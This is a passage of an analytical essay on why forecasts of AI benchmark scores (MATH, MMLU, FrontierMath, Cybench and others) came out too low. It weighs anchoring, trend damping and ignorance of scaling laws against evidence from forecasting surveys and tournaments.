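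A combined index resembles the first case because it averages many tests, so a breakthrough on one barely changes it. MATH in 2021 was closer to the second case. It also had no trend for forecasters to extend, and neither did FrontierMath when OpenAI announced o3.

Extrapolation also fails on an index if a new method changes the rate of progress. AI Impacts found several such cases among its historical trends. The maximum temperature at which a material superconducts rose by 0.41 kelvin a year before the discovery of a new compound in 1987, and by 5.7 kelvin a year afterwards. The airspeed record rose by 16 mph a year until a British jet broke it in 1956, and then by 129 mph a year.

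The capabilities index changed in the same way. Adding 6 points a year to Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score of 130 in June 2024 gives a forecast of about 142 for June 2026. The record that month was 162.5, according to Epoch AI. About two-thirds of the 20-point gap comes from the steeper trend after September 2024, and most of the rest from the initial jump.

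## Anchoring on current scores and past difficulty

The straight-line forecast for the capabilities index was too low because progress had sped up. Trend damping, the tendency to expect less change than a trend implies, makes forecasts too low even when a trend continues at its old pace. One possible cause of trend damping is anchoring on a prominent number, such as the current score.

Tversky and Kahneman's *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974) describes the best-known demonstration of anchoring. They spun a wheel of fortune rigged to stop at 10 or 65, then asked people to estimate what percentage of United Nations members were African countries. The median estimate was 25% among people who saw 10 and 45% among those who saw 65. Unlike the number on the wheel, a benchmark's current score is relevant to the forecast, so it is a sensible starting point, but forecasters go wrong if they stop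 adjusting too soon.

The table shows how these errors differ from exponential growth bias in an example where a benchmark's record score has risen by six points a year to 32% and will keep rising at that pace.

| Years ahead | Actual | Ignores compounding | Adjusts half as far as needed | Expects each gain to be 70% of the last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 38% | 38% | 35% | 36% |
| 2 | 44% | 44% | 38% | 39% |
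| 3 | 50% | 50% | 41% | 41% |

Someone who ignores compounding gets every year right, because adding the same amount each year is correct here. The other two forecasters are nine points too low after three years, although both know how fast the score has been rising. The forecaster in the last column uses the formula

forecast = current score + b(φ + φ² + … + φ^h)

where b is the last yearly gain, h is the number of years ahead, and φ is the share of each gain that the forecaster expects to see again the next year. With φ at 0.7, the forecast never rises above 46%.

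### Why people damp trends

*Intuitive Time-Series Extrapolation* (Eggleton, 1982) and *Factors Affecting Judgmental Forecasts and Confidence Intervals* (Lawrence and Makridakis, 1989) found trend damping when people extended a series of past values by judgement. With trend damping, forecasts are usually too low for rising series and too high for falling ones. The students who overestimated Timmers and Wagenaar's shrinking quantities fit this pattern.

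Harvey and Reimers (2013), in *Trend Damping*, tested three explanations for trend damping. People might adjust too little from the last value, they might drift towards the average of the other trends they see in the same session, or they might have learned from experience that trends usually fade. Adjusting too little can't explain why people predicted more change than the trend implied when a series rose only slightly or was already levelling off. The other series in a session did affect the forecasts, but the pattern remained when each person saw only one series, which supports the third explanation.

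On that account, damping is a sensible adaptation because most real trends eventually level off. The SQuAD 2.0 and WikiSQL records did, and the Metaculus crowd would have forecast them better by damping more. But damping can fail badly when a trend is accelerating. Harvey and Reimers's results suggest that people damp steep and accelerating trends most, and several measures of AI progress have been both steep and accelerating since 2024.

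### Do forecasts follow the number on display?

Steinhardt's Hypermind contest may have encouraged anchoring. A forecaster who took part in both that contest and the XPT recalled that Hypermind plotted the current values next to each question, and guessed that this lowered uninformed participants' forecasts. That guess fits the 2022 forecast for MATH, which was less than six points above the displayed record of 6.9%, but it doesn't fit the forecast of 52% for 2025.

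A benchmark's reputation for difficulty can also be an anchor. The person who called MATH pointless did so because it seemed out of reach, and Steinhardt admitted he had had a similar worry. He was surprised that forecasters expected more than 50% by 2025, partly because the score was only 6.9% and partly because most people would get less than half the problems right. In giving the second reason, he used what is hard for people as a guide to what is hard for AI.

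The AI Digest survey provides better evidence because its organisers published what respondents saw. *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) reports that the organisers gave the best Cybench score as 35%, unaware that the US government's AI Safety Institute had measured OpenAI's o1 at 45%. The median forecast of 62% implied a gain of 1.1 in log-odds from 35%. The same gain from 45% would have produced a forecast of about 71% and removed almost half of the 20-point miss.

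That doesn't establish anchoring. As with the outdated revenue figure in the same survey, a forecaster who starts from an old record and adjusts by the right amount will still be too low. Records can only rise, so surveys that display old ones will tend to produce low forecasts even from people with no bias.

On SWE-bench Verified, Epoch AI similarly found that some people who forecast slower progress had started from a score of 55%, although OpenAI had since reported 71.7% for o3. The organisers updated their reference numbers several weeks after the survey opened. Binksmith and colleagues didn't count o3's score because the model had five attempts at each problem. Under the survey's rules, the record at the end of 2024 was therefore 62%, which was closer to these respondents' starting point. Whatever effect the old figure had, the median forecast was still seven points too high.

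### FrontierMath before and after o3

The median forecast for FrontierMath was almost exactly right, even though the record stood at 2% when the survey opened. But that median combined low forecasts from before the o3 announcement with high ones from after it, so its accuracy is not clear evidence against anchoring. Epoch AI gives the earlier group's shortfall as 30%, which must mean percentage points, since Binksmith and colleagues report that o3's score of 24% had already exceeded that group's median.

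| | Record displayed | Approximate median forecast | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before o3 | 2% | 11% | 30 points too low |
| After o3 | 24% | 51% | 10 points too high |

About two-thirds of respondents answered after the announcement, according to figures in the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*. If most had answered before it, the median would have been much too low.

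Forecasts therefore rose with the displayed number, as anchoring predicts, but any sensible forecaster would also have raised their forecast after such a jump. Anchoring is a weaker explanation for the size of the change. The record rose by 22 points and the median forecast by about 40, so respondents must also have decided that progress would be faster from then on. If they had adjusted too little from 24%, their forecasts should have been below 40.7%, not above it.

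RE-Bench is a rough control. The record score shown to forecasters barely changed during the survey, from 0.60 to 0.61. In discussing RE-Bench, Binksmith and colleagues nevertheless note that forecasts submitted after the o3 announcement were generally higher. These respondents were reacting to news about AI rather than to a new score. But people chose when to answer, and those who answered late may have been more optimistic anyway.

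The survey also displayed human scores, which could have pulled forecasts upward. On RE-Bench the best human result was 1.27, and on OSWorld computer-science students had completed 72.4% of the tasks. The median forecasts were 1.1 and 60%, each 74% of the way from the best AI score to the human one. Respondents may have treated human performance as a target and forecast scores slightly below it. With only two benchmarks, the matching percentages could also be a coincidence. Some respondents clearly ignored the numbers they were given, because they forecast RE-Bench scores above 1.82, the maximum implied by the survey's own background material.

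### The reasons forecasters wrote down

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) analyses 1.7 million words that LEAP's panellists wrote to explain many of their forecasts, grouped by whether the forecast was high or low. The table sorts the reasons about benchmarks from these explanations and from the AI Digest survey into four kinds.

| Kind of reason | Examples | Usual forecast |
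|---|---|---|
| Current level | SWE-bench Verified stands at 55% | Lower |
| Difficulty | Cybench tasks are hard; OSWorld needs visual skills that language models lack; FrontierMath is at the limit of human ability | Lower |
| Expected slowdown | FrontierMath is nearing the flat top of its S-curve; good mathematical training data is scarce; AI companies may lose interest in the test | Lower |
| Explicit extrapolation | FrontierMath scores gain about five points every couple of months; MATH went from 7% to 90% in three years | Higher |

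Murphy and colleagues don't count how often each reason came up. Anchoring would also be hard to find in their material, because panellists could win $200 for a thoughtful explanation and so had little incentive to write that they had just added a bit to the current score. In the AI Digest survey, people who forecast less than 0.9 on RE-Bench mostly gave no real argument, and one called the answer "a naive guess". Anchoring is most likely in answers like that one, but the lack of a stated reason can't confirm it.

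Task difficulty is the best-documented reason for low forecasts. Epoch AI read the few dozen explanations for Cybench forecasts and concluded that respondents had cited the tasks' difficulty instead of extending the trend. The survey may have encouraged this by mentioning that the fastest human team took almost 25 hours to solve the hardest task. But Epoch AI's analyst couldn't tell how respondents turned difficulty into a particular number. Many respondents also mistakenly thought that AI companies would avoid publishing high cybersecurity scores for fear of scrutiny, which is unrelated to anchoring.

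In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, LEAP superforecaster Dan Mayland says he has to stop his own sense of difficulty from affecting his forecasts, because tasks people find extremely hard may be fairly easy for a system with enormous computing power. He gave a 40% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics by 2030, compared with the panel's median of about 20%. Mayland also co-authored the LEAP research, so he has probably thought about such errors more than most panellists.

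Many forecasters who predicted low scores thought that the fastest progress on FrontierMath was over and that scores would soon level off. The record they saw was 19%, which would be past the steepest point of a symmetric S-curve only if the ceiling were below 38%. The record passed 38% by the end of the year. These forecasters were right to expect an S-curve but misjudged where they were on it.

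Another panellist, answering a question about driverless taxis, expected growth at Waymo, the market leader, to be "more like linear instead of exponential" because each new city needs separate work. A researcher who saw only the numerical forecast might blame exponential growth bias, even though the panellist had considered exponential growth and rejected it.

### Forecasts lower than a straight line

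LEAP's numerical forecasts are stronger evidence than its quotations because panellists forecast the same benchmark for several dates. The last column of the next table shows what the scores would be if they kept rising by the same number of points a year as in the panel's first step.

| Benchmark and group | Starting score | First forecast | Later forecast | Straight line at the later date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
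| FrontierMath, experts | 19% (April 2025) | 31% (end of 2025) | 55% (end of 2027) | 65% |
| FrontierMath, public | 19% (April 2025) | 27% (end of 2025) | 38% (end of 2027) | 50% |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), experts | 7% (late 2025) | 14% (2026) | 33% (end of 2030) | about 42% |

In all three rows, the later forecast is below the straight line. Neither exponential growth bias nor the kind of anchoring in the first table, in which people adjust by a fixed share of the true change, can produce this pattern. The expected gains shrink over time, as they do in trend damping.

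The ceiling doesn't explain the fading either. Scores between 31% and 55% are in the steepest part of an S-shaped curve. In log-odds, the experts' FrontierMath forecasts rise by 0.9 a year until the end of 2025, 0.5 a year for the next two years and 0.3 a year until 2030, when they expected a score of 75%. The medians for different dates may come from different people, but that alone is unlikely to bend all three series the same way. The experts' forecasts for eight-hour tasks faded similarly.

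The experts were cautious even in the first step of their forecast, to the end of 2025. The FrontierMath record had risen from about 1% in June 2024 to 19% in April 2025. Continuing that rise in a straight line gives 34% for the end of the year, and one panellist's faster estimate of five points every couple of months gives 40%. The median expert forecast was 31%, and the actual result was 40.7%. Straight-line extrapolation, which supposedly makes people underestimate AI, would have been closer to the result than the median forecast was.

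Hypermind's contestants, by contrast, forecast that progress on MATH would accelerate, so AI forecasters don't always damp trends. Damping may depend on whether they can see a trend. FrontierMath scores had just risen by 18 points in ten months, whereas MATH had hardly any past progress to damp.

Forecasts for driverless taxis show how much damping can matter over a longer period. LEAP told panellists that they provided 0.27% of US ride-hailing trips at the end of 2024. Mayland assumed that this share would double every year, giving 2.2% for 2027 and 17.3% for 2030. The median superforecaster answered 2% and 8%. The two forecasts are close for 2027, but over the next three years the median superforecaster expected two doublings where Mayland expected three. Both started from the same number, so the difference comes from how long they expected growth to continue. Murphy and colleagues report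 medians of 7% and 20% for experts, who are very unlikely to have been anchored on 0.27%.

### Are the misses largest where scores start low?

If people adjust too little from the current score, their largest errors should come when the score has the most room to rise. The largest errors were mostly on benchmarks with low starting scores, such as MATH, LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), and FrontierMath before the o3 announcement. The forecast for SWE-bench Verified, which started above 50%, was too high.

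Saturation and exponential growth bias predict this pattern too, so it is consistent with anchoring but doesn't favour it.

Two benchmarks with nearly the same starting score are more informative. The AI Digest survey displayed scores of 24% for FrontierMath, after the o3 announcement, and 24.5% for OSWorld. The median forecast was about ten points too high on FrontierMath and about 13 points too low on OSWorld. If the displayed score were the main influence, the two errors should have been in the same direction. FrontierMath's score had just jumped and OSWorld's hadn't, so recent change seems to have influenced forecasters more than the score itself did. However, the changes to OSWorld's tasks make its error less certain.

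### How to separate anchoring from growth bias

An experiment that varies the true starting value while keeping the growth rate fixed can't separate anchoring from exponential growth bias, because both can produce the same forecasts. Suppose a time horizon doubles every four months and participants forecast it a year ahead. The correct answer is 16 hours from a starting value of two hours, and 32 hours from a starting value of four. Someone who ignores compounding would answer 8 and 16 hours, as would someone who compounds correctly but moves only three-sevenths of the way from the starting value to the correct answer.

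A better design would vary only which number is most prominent. Researchers could tell everyone that the horizon is two hours today and doubles every four months. Half the participants would see today's two hours in a large headline, and the other half would see the 15 minutes from a year ago. Someone who ignores compounding would answer 8 hours in both groups, because the formulas for exponential growth bias contain no term for an irrelevant number. If the 15-minute group gave lower answers, anchoring would be the likely cause.

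The researchers could then repeat the question with a horizon that rises by two hours every four months. The correct answer would be 8 hours, and exponential growth bias would cause no error. Someone who adjusts only three-sevenths of the way would answer about 4.6 hours. Both versions would have to state that growth will continue at the given rate, so that nobody answers low because they expect a slowdown.

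## Unfamiliarity with scaling results

In such an experiment, researchers would tell people how fast the horizon grows. People who forecast AI benchmarks have to estimate the growth rate themselves, and those who didn't know the research on scaling, or hadn't seen the latest papers, may have had no reason to expect fast gains. Their forecasts would then be too low even if they understood compounding perfectly.

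A forecaster can understand the scaling laws and still miss an important paper or not know last month's record. The evidence that forecasters missed papers is much stronger than the evidence that they didn't know the scaling laws.

### What the laws predict

A language model learns by predicting the next token, a word or piece of a word, in a text. Researchers call its average error the loss. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models of many sizes, the largest with 1.5 billion parameters, and found that the loss falls along a power law. When training text and compute are plentiful, the formula is

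L = (8.8 × 10¹³ / N)^0.076

where N is the number of parameters, leaving out those that store the vocabulary. Doubling N multiplies the loss by 2^−0.076, or about 0.95, so a model twice as large has a loss 5% lower. Doubling compute, if researchers spend it well, lowers the loss by about 3.4%. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes these as diminishing returns, since every further reduction of a few percent requires another doubling.

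If compute doubles every five months, the loss falls by about 8% a year under this formula. Someone who ignored compounding and subtracted 8% of the original loss each year would expect 76% of it to remain after three years, instead of the correct 78%. Exponential growth bias would therefore hardly affect a forecast of the loss.

Two years later, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, revised the advice on how to spend compute. Given ten times the budget, Kaplan and colleagues would have made a model 5.5 times larger and used only 1.8 times as much text. After training more than 400 models, Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that size and text should grow in equal proportion. Their formula is

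L = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

where D is the number of training tokens. The 1.69 is the loss that would remain for a perfect model, because nobody can predict text with certainty. To test their advice, they trained Chinchilla with the same compute as Gopher, an earlier model with four times as many parameters.

| | Gopher | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 280 billion | 70 billion |
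| Training tokens | 300 billion | 1.4 trillion |
| Loss according to the formula | 1.99 | 1.94 |
| MMLU score | 60.0% | 67.6% |

Under the formula, Chinchilla's loss is about 3% lower than Gopher's. Even an infinitely large model trained on Gopher's 300 billion tokens would have a loss of about 1.94, so the shortage of training text raised Gopher's loss far more than its limited size did.

Neither formula can be used to predict that a 3% lower loss would raise a model's MMLU score by 7.6 points. Kaplan and colleagues left open whether a lower loss would improve performance on language tasks at all, and warned that the smooth decline in loss "may hide seemingly qualitative changes in capability." The effect also varies by subject. Hoffmann and colleagues report that Chinchilla beat Gopher in 51 of MMLU's 57 subjects but did worse in four, including college mathematics and formal logic. A forecaster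 who knew only that the loss was falling would have had little reason to expect a large improvement in mathematics.

### The people who made MATH knew about scaling

In *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset*, Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2021) cite Kaplan and colleagues and say that larger models are solving most other text-based tasks, but argue that MATH is an exception. They estimate that a model would need about 10³⁵ parameters to score 40% if trends continued.

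The estimate follows from their results for four sizes of GPT-2. Scores rose from 5.4% at 0.1 billion parameters to 6.9% at 1.5 billion, or about 1.3 points for each tenfold increase in size. At that pace, another 33 points would take about 26 tenfold increases.

This estimate extends a straight line through percentage scores, so it ignores the S-shape. Each tenfold increase in model size added 0.22 to the log-odds, and continuing that trend to 40% gives a model of about 10¹⁹ parameters. This is about 10¹⁶ times smaller than the straight-line estimate, but still far too big to build. The scores of PaLM, which Google later turned into Minerva, rose more steeply with size. Even on PaLM's trend, reaching 40% would have taken a model roughly 80 to 280 times as large as the biggest PaLM, depending on which sizes one uses to fit the trend.

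So "Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset" was probably right that size alone wouldn't produce a high score soon. It said progress would need "new algorithmic advancements from the broader research community", and Minerva, which was trained on mathematical text and used majority voting, appeared fifteen months later. According to Planned Obsolescence, the paper implied that good performance would take a while, though it gave no date. If it did predict a long wait, it underestimated how quickly other researchers would find better methods, which no scaling law predicts.

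"Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset" reported that training on a large collection of mathematics exercises let a model with 0.1 billion parameters do about as well as one 130 times larger without that training, which was a clue to what would work. Misleadingly, it also found that models that wrote out their working before answering scored lower than models that answered immediately. A close reader in 2021 could have become more optimistic about mathematical training text and more pessimistic about step-by-step reasoning.

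Steinhardt co-wrote the paper, so his surprise that Hypermind's contestants expected more than 50% by 2025 isn't independent of the paper's pessimism about scale. In *AI forecasting one year in* he argues that the typical machine-learning researcher would have forecast even less than he did, but his evidence is mostly his impression that he was more optimistic than his colleagues. Still, the contestants were professional generalists, and at least one researcher who knew the scaling results well thought their forecasts were too bold. Knowledge of scaling may therefore have lowered expectations for MATH in 2021.

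MMLU was different because scores on it rose readily as models grew. According to Hoffmann and colleagues, the 73 forecasters in Hypermind's contest predicted that the top score would be 57.1% in June 2022 and 63.4% in June 2023. Gopher passed the first figure in 2021, and Chinchilla passed the second in March 2022, fifteen months early. Someone familiar with scaling would have had good reason to predict higher scores, even without anticipating Chinchilla's better use of compute.

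### Forecasters who missed recent papers

The clearest sign that forecasters didn't know about recent results is the superforecasters' first round of MATH forecasts in the XPT. Their 95th percentile for 2024, 55%, was less than five points above Minerva's score. It's hard to see why anyone who knew that score would give a five-point gain in two years only a 5% chance. Some of them probably answered before Minerva came out or before they heard about it. Steinhardt suggested that the experts may have done better at this stage simply because they had seen the result in time.

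The superforecasters' later revision is better evidence than a comparison between groups, because it shows how the same people changed their forecasts after getting new information. They raised their MATH forecasts substantially, as we would expect if ignorance had kept them low, but not enough. In August 2023, Metaculus's forecast implied a 25% chance that the 2024 MATH record would exceed even their revised 95th percentile, and a 50% chance for MMLU. The corresponding chances for the experts' forecasts were 15% and 30%. Everyone had heard of Minerva by then, so something else must explain why forecasts were still low or too narrow.

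Hypermind's 2022 forecast for MMLU also shows the limits of this explanation. A month before the forecasts closed, Steinhardt had published his higher estimate, based on combining Minerva's and Chinchilla's advances, so anyone who followed the subject could have used it. But GPT-4 went on to score 86.4%, which was 13.9 points above the median forecast of 72.5%, and using Steinhardt's 74.2% instead would have reduced that error by only 1.7 points.

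The forecasters also expected surprisingly little progress given the recent gains. According to Planned Obsolescence, the MMLU record had been 44% in 2021 and had risen by about 24 points in less than a year, yet the new median forecast was only five points above the latest record. The actual gain over the next year was 19 points. Forecasters who had checked the record could see the recent rise without knowing any scaling law, so trend damping seems a better explanation than unfamiliarity with scaling results. Some forecasts may also have been out of date if people entered them early and never revised them.

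The best-informed people sometimes don't forecast. One participant in both Hypermind's contest and the XPT skipped the MMLU question because they had known GPT-4's score many months before its release. Excluding such people is fair, but it makes the crowd less informed just when an unpublished result is about to raise the record.

### Experts and enthusiasts

In the XPT, experts gave the four AI outcomes about two and a half times the probability that superforecasters did, but they weren't better forecasters in general. Across all 38 resolved questions, the Forecasting Research Institute found that the most and least accurate groups of participants differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be due to chance. A sample of the educated public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. The experts may have done better only on AI because they knew more about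 it, or because they tended to expect rapid progress in their own field. The second explanation would also fit the climate experts' forecasts for carbon capture.

Self-selection makes these explanations hard to separate. People who expect AI to improve quickly are more likely to work on it, read the papers and answer surveys about it. They would give higher forecasts even if their reading had taught them nothing useful. When scores rise quickly, their optimism is hard to distinguish from expertise.

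Forecasts for FrontierMath show how much the choice of respondents can matter. After OpenAI announced o3, the AI Digest survey's median forecast for the end of 2025 was about 51%. LEAP's experts, who started from the April 2025 record of 19%, gave a median of 31%. The actual score was 40.7%, about halfway between the two. Both groups could have known about scaling and reasoning models, yet their forecasts differed by 20 points, as much as the largest error in the AI Digest survey. Part of the difference may be because the AI Digest respondents saw a higher starting score.

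The AI Digest respondents were fairly close to unbiased on benchmarks. Their medians were too low by an average of 6.5 points on the four benchmarks that use percentages, mostly because of Cybench. They did worse on other questions about AI. Epoch AI reports that they gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its risk rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats from medium to high during 2025, which it did. One such event is little evidence of bias, but the respondents also expected only about half of the AI companies' actual revenue, so following AI closely evidently didn't prevent low forecasts in general.

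AI Impacts' surveys of machine-learning experts show a similar pattern. Planned Obsolescence reports that in 2016 the experts were reasonably well calibrated overall, though they expected too much progress in games and robotics and too little in language. In mid-2022 they thought AI was still years from writing an essay for a high-school history class, but within months ChatGPT and GPT-4 could write one. Kaplan and colleagues' paper had been public for more than two years, but machine learning is a large field, and researchers in other parts of it may know little about scaling.

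Discussions between experts and generalists didn't always spread the better information, either. In the XPT, experts began with much higher forecasts than superforecasters for spending on the largest AI experiments. According to a commenter on the Planned Obsolescence essay who checked the tournament's report, experts lowered their forecasts after the discussions by more than superforecasters raised theirs. Spending turned out higher than both groups' final medians, so the experts had moved in the wrong direction.

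### Predicting scores from compute

A forecaster who knows the scaling laws still has to predict test scores from compute. Epoch AI's *How predictable is language model benchmark performance* (2023) does this by fitting a curve directly to the scores. It covers 36 model sizes from 11 families, and the largest used about 100,000 times as much compute as the smallest. Overall performance on MMLU and BIG-Bench, a large collection of varied tasks, rose fairly smoothly with compute and was consistent with an S-curve. Epoch AI concludes that extrapolating from compute is a promising way to forecast AI capabilities.

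Compute alone can't predict benchmark scores exactly, however. Gopher and Chinchilla were trained with the same amount of compute but scored 7.6 points apart on MMLU, so a formula based only on compute must be wrong by at least 3.8 points for one of them. On BIG-Bench, where Hoffmann and colleagues found a gap of 10.7 points, the error for one of them must be at least 5.3 points. Errors would be much larger on MATH, since extra mathematical training raised the largest PaLM model's score by 25 points.

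Forecasting a future score also requires estimating how much compute developers will use by then. If a forecaster expects a third of the actual amount, Kaplan and colleagues' formula gives a loss about 6% too high, which is more than the estimated gap between Gopher and Chinchilla. The XPT's participants expected the most expensive training run of 2030 to cost only $100 million to $180 million, while Planned Obsolescence expected the cost to pass $1 billion by 2025. With spending estimates that low, the participants could have underestimated scores even if they had known exactly how scores improve with compute.

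Extrapolating scores by date doesn't require forecasting compute, but a new benchmark has few past scores to extrapolate. Epoch AI's analyst, who had thought 75% was a reasonable forecast for FrontierMath in 2025, relied partly on simulations based on the limited data then available. He also reasoned from the difficulty of the problems. About a quarter were undergraduate level, half graduate and a quarter research, so a system that could solve the first two groups would score about 75%. He later concluded that these levels don't closely match how difficult the problems are for AI, especially since a system can sometimes guess an answer from an informal argument.

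A forecast of 75% would have been 34 points too high, nearly as large as Hypermind's 38-point error on MATH. The analyst knew the benchmark, the scaling results and the latest models. He could therefore rule out a forecast near the old record of 2%, but a very wide range of scores was still plausible.

### Did forecasters learn from their mistakes?

If ignorance caused the low forecasts, the errors should shrink as people learn about scaling and recent results, whereas a bias in how people perceive compounding should persist even among those who know the facts. The next table lists the median forecasts in order.

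| Year of forecast | Who answered | Benchmark and date | Median forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Hypermind contestants | MATH, June 2022 | 38 points too low |
| 2021 | Hypermind contestants | MMLU, June 2022 | 10.5 points too low |
| 2022 | Hypermind contestants | MMLU, June 2023 | 14 points too low |
| 2024–25 | AI Digest respondents | Four benchmarks, end of 2025 | 6.5 points too low on average |
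| 2025 | LEAP experts | FrontierMath, end of 2025 | 10 points too low |
| Late 2025 | LEAP experts | LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), 2026 | at least 19 points too low |

The later errors are all smaller than the first, which is some evidence of learning. But the MATH forecast was unusual because Minerva set the record on the last possible day. Without that forecast, the errors don't decline steadily. The benchmarks also changed, as did the respondents, from professional generalists to AI enthusiasts to a panel that includes economists and policy researchers. Even a clear decline therefore wouldn't show that any individual had improved.

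Only Hypermind's forecasts allow a comparison across years on the same platform and the same tests, though the contestants may have changed. The forecasts improved greatly on MATH, where the 2023 result fell within the forecast range, but got slightly worse on MMLU. Forecasters had seen large underestimates on both benchmarks in 2022, so a general lesson about fast progress should have helped with both.

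Steinhardt's record improved more clearly. In 2021 he was more pessimistic than the Hypermind crowd, but a year later he forecast both benchmarks well. He already knew the scaling results in 2021, so discovering them can't explain his improvement. He had since seen Minerva and Chinchilla, and worked through the likely sources of progress instead of relying on an impression. In *Forecasting ML Benchmarks in 2023*, he thought making Minerva larger would be an expensive way to improve it, since the biggest version scored only seven points more than one about a ninth of its size. He correctly expected scale to be the main source of gains on MMLU. He attributed some of other experts' apparent improvement to effort and selection.

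More frequent updating doesn't necessarily make forecasts more accurate. Open Philanthropy cites a March 2023 analysis in which Metaculus did worse on some AI questions than on its average question, and worse on AI questions with more updates than on those with fewer. People may update most often when events are hardest to predict, so this doesn't show that updating makes forecasts less accurate.

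The gap between experts and superforecasters seems to have narrowed. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the two groups in LEAP usually expect similar progress, although experts tend to expect more when the groups disagree. On two later questions, about ForecastBench and eight-hour tasks, the superforecasters' median dates were earlier than the experts'. Superforecasters who hadn't followed AI in 2022 may have caught up by reading about it, as the ignorance explanation would predict.

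Forecasts remained inaccurate even after forecasters caught up with the experts. By the time LEAP asked about LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), in November and December 2025, the scaling laws were almost six years old and reasoning models had been out for more than a year. The median expert forecast was still too low, though the test had only 15 problems. Panellists also disagreed widely about future progress. A quarter of the superforecasters expected a score of at least 60% by 2030, while the median expert expected 33%. Differences in knowledge may explain some of this disagreement, but people who have read the same papers can still disagree about how long fast progress will last.

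Exponential growth bias and trend damping can both persist among people who know the latest results, so either could explain these late misses. Trend damping is the better candidate because LEAP's experts expected yearly gains to shrink.

LEAP could provide a better test because it surveys the same panel repeatedly. Researchers could ask its members about comparable benchmarks every year, record which recent results each person knew, and brief a random half of them on scaling. They could then see whether the information raises forecasts and whether it makes them more accurate. They would need benchmarks with both slow and fast progress, since a briefing that only made forecasters more optimistic would seem informative whenever scores rose quickly.
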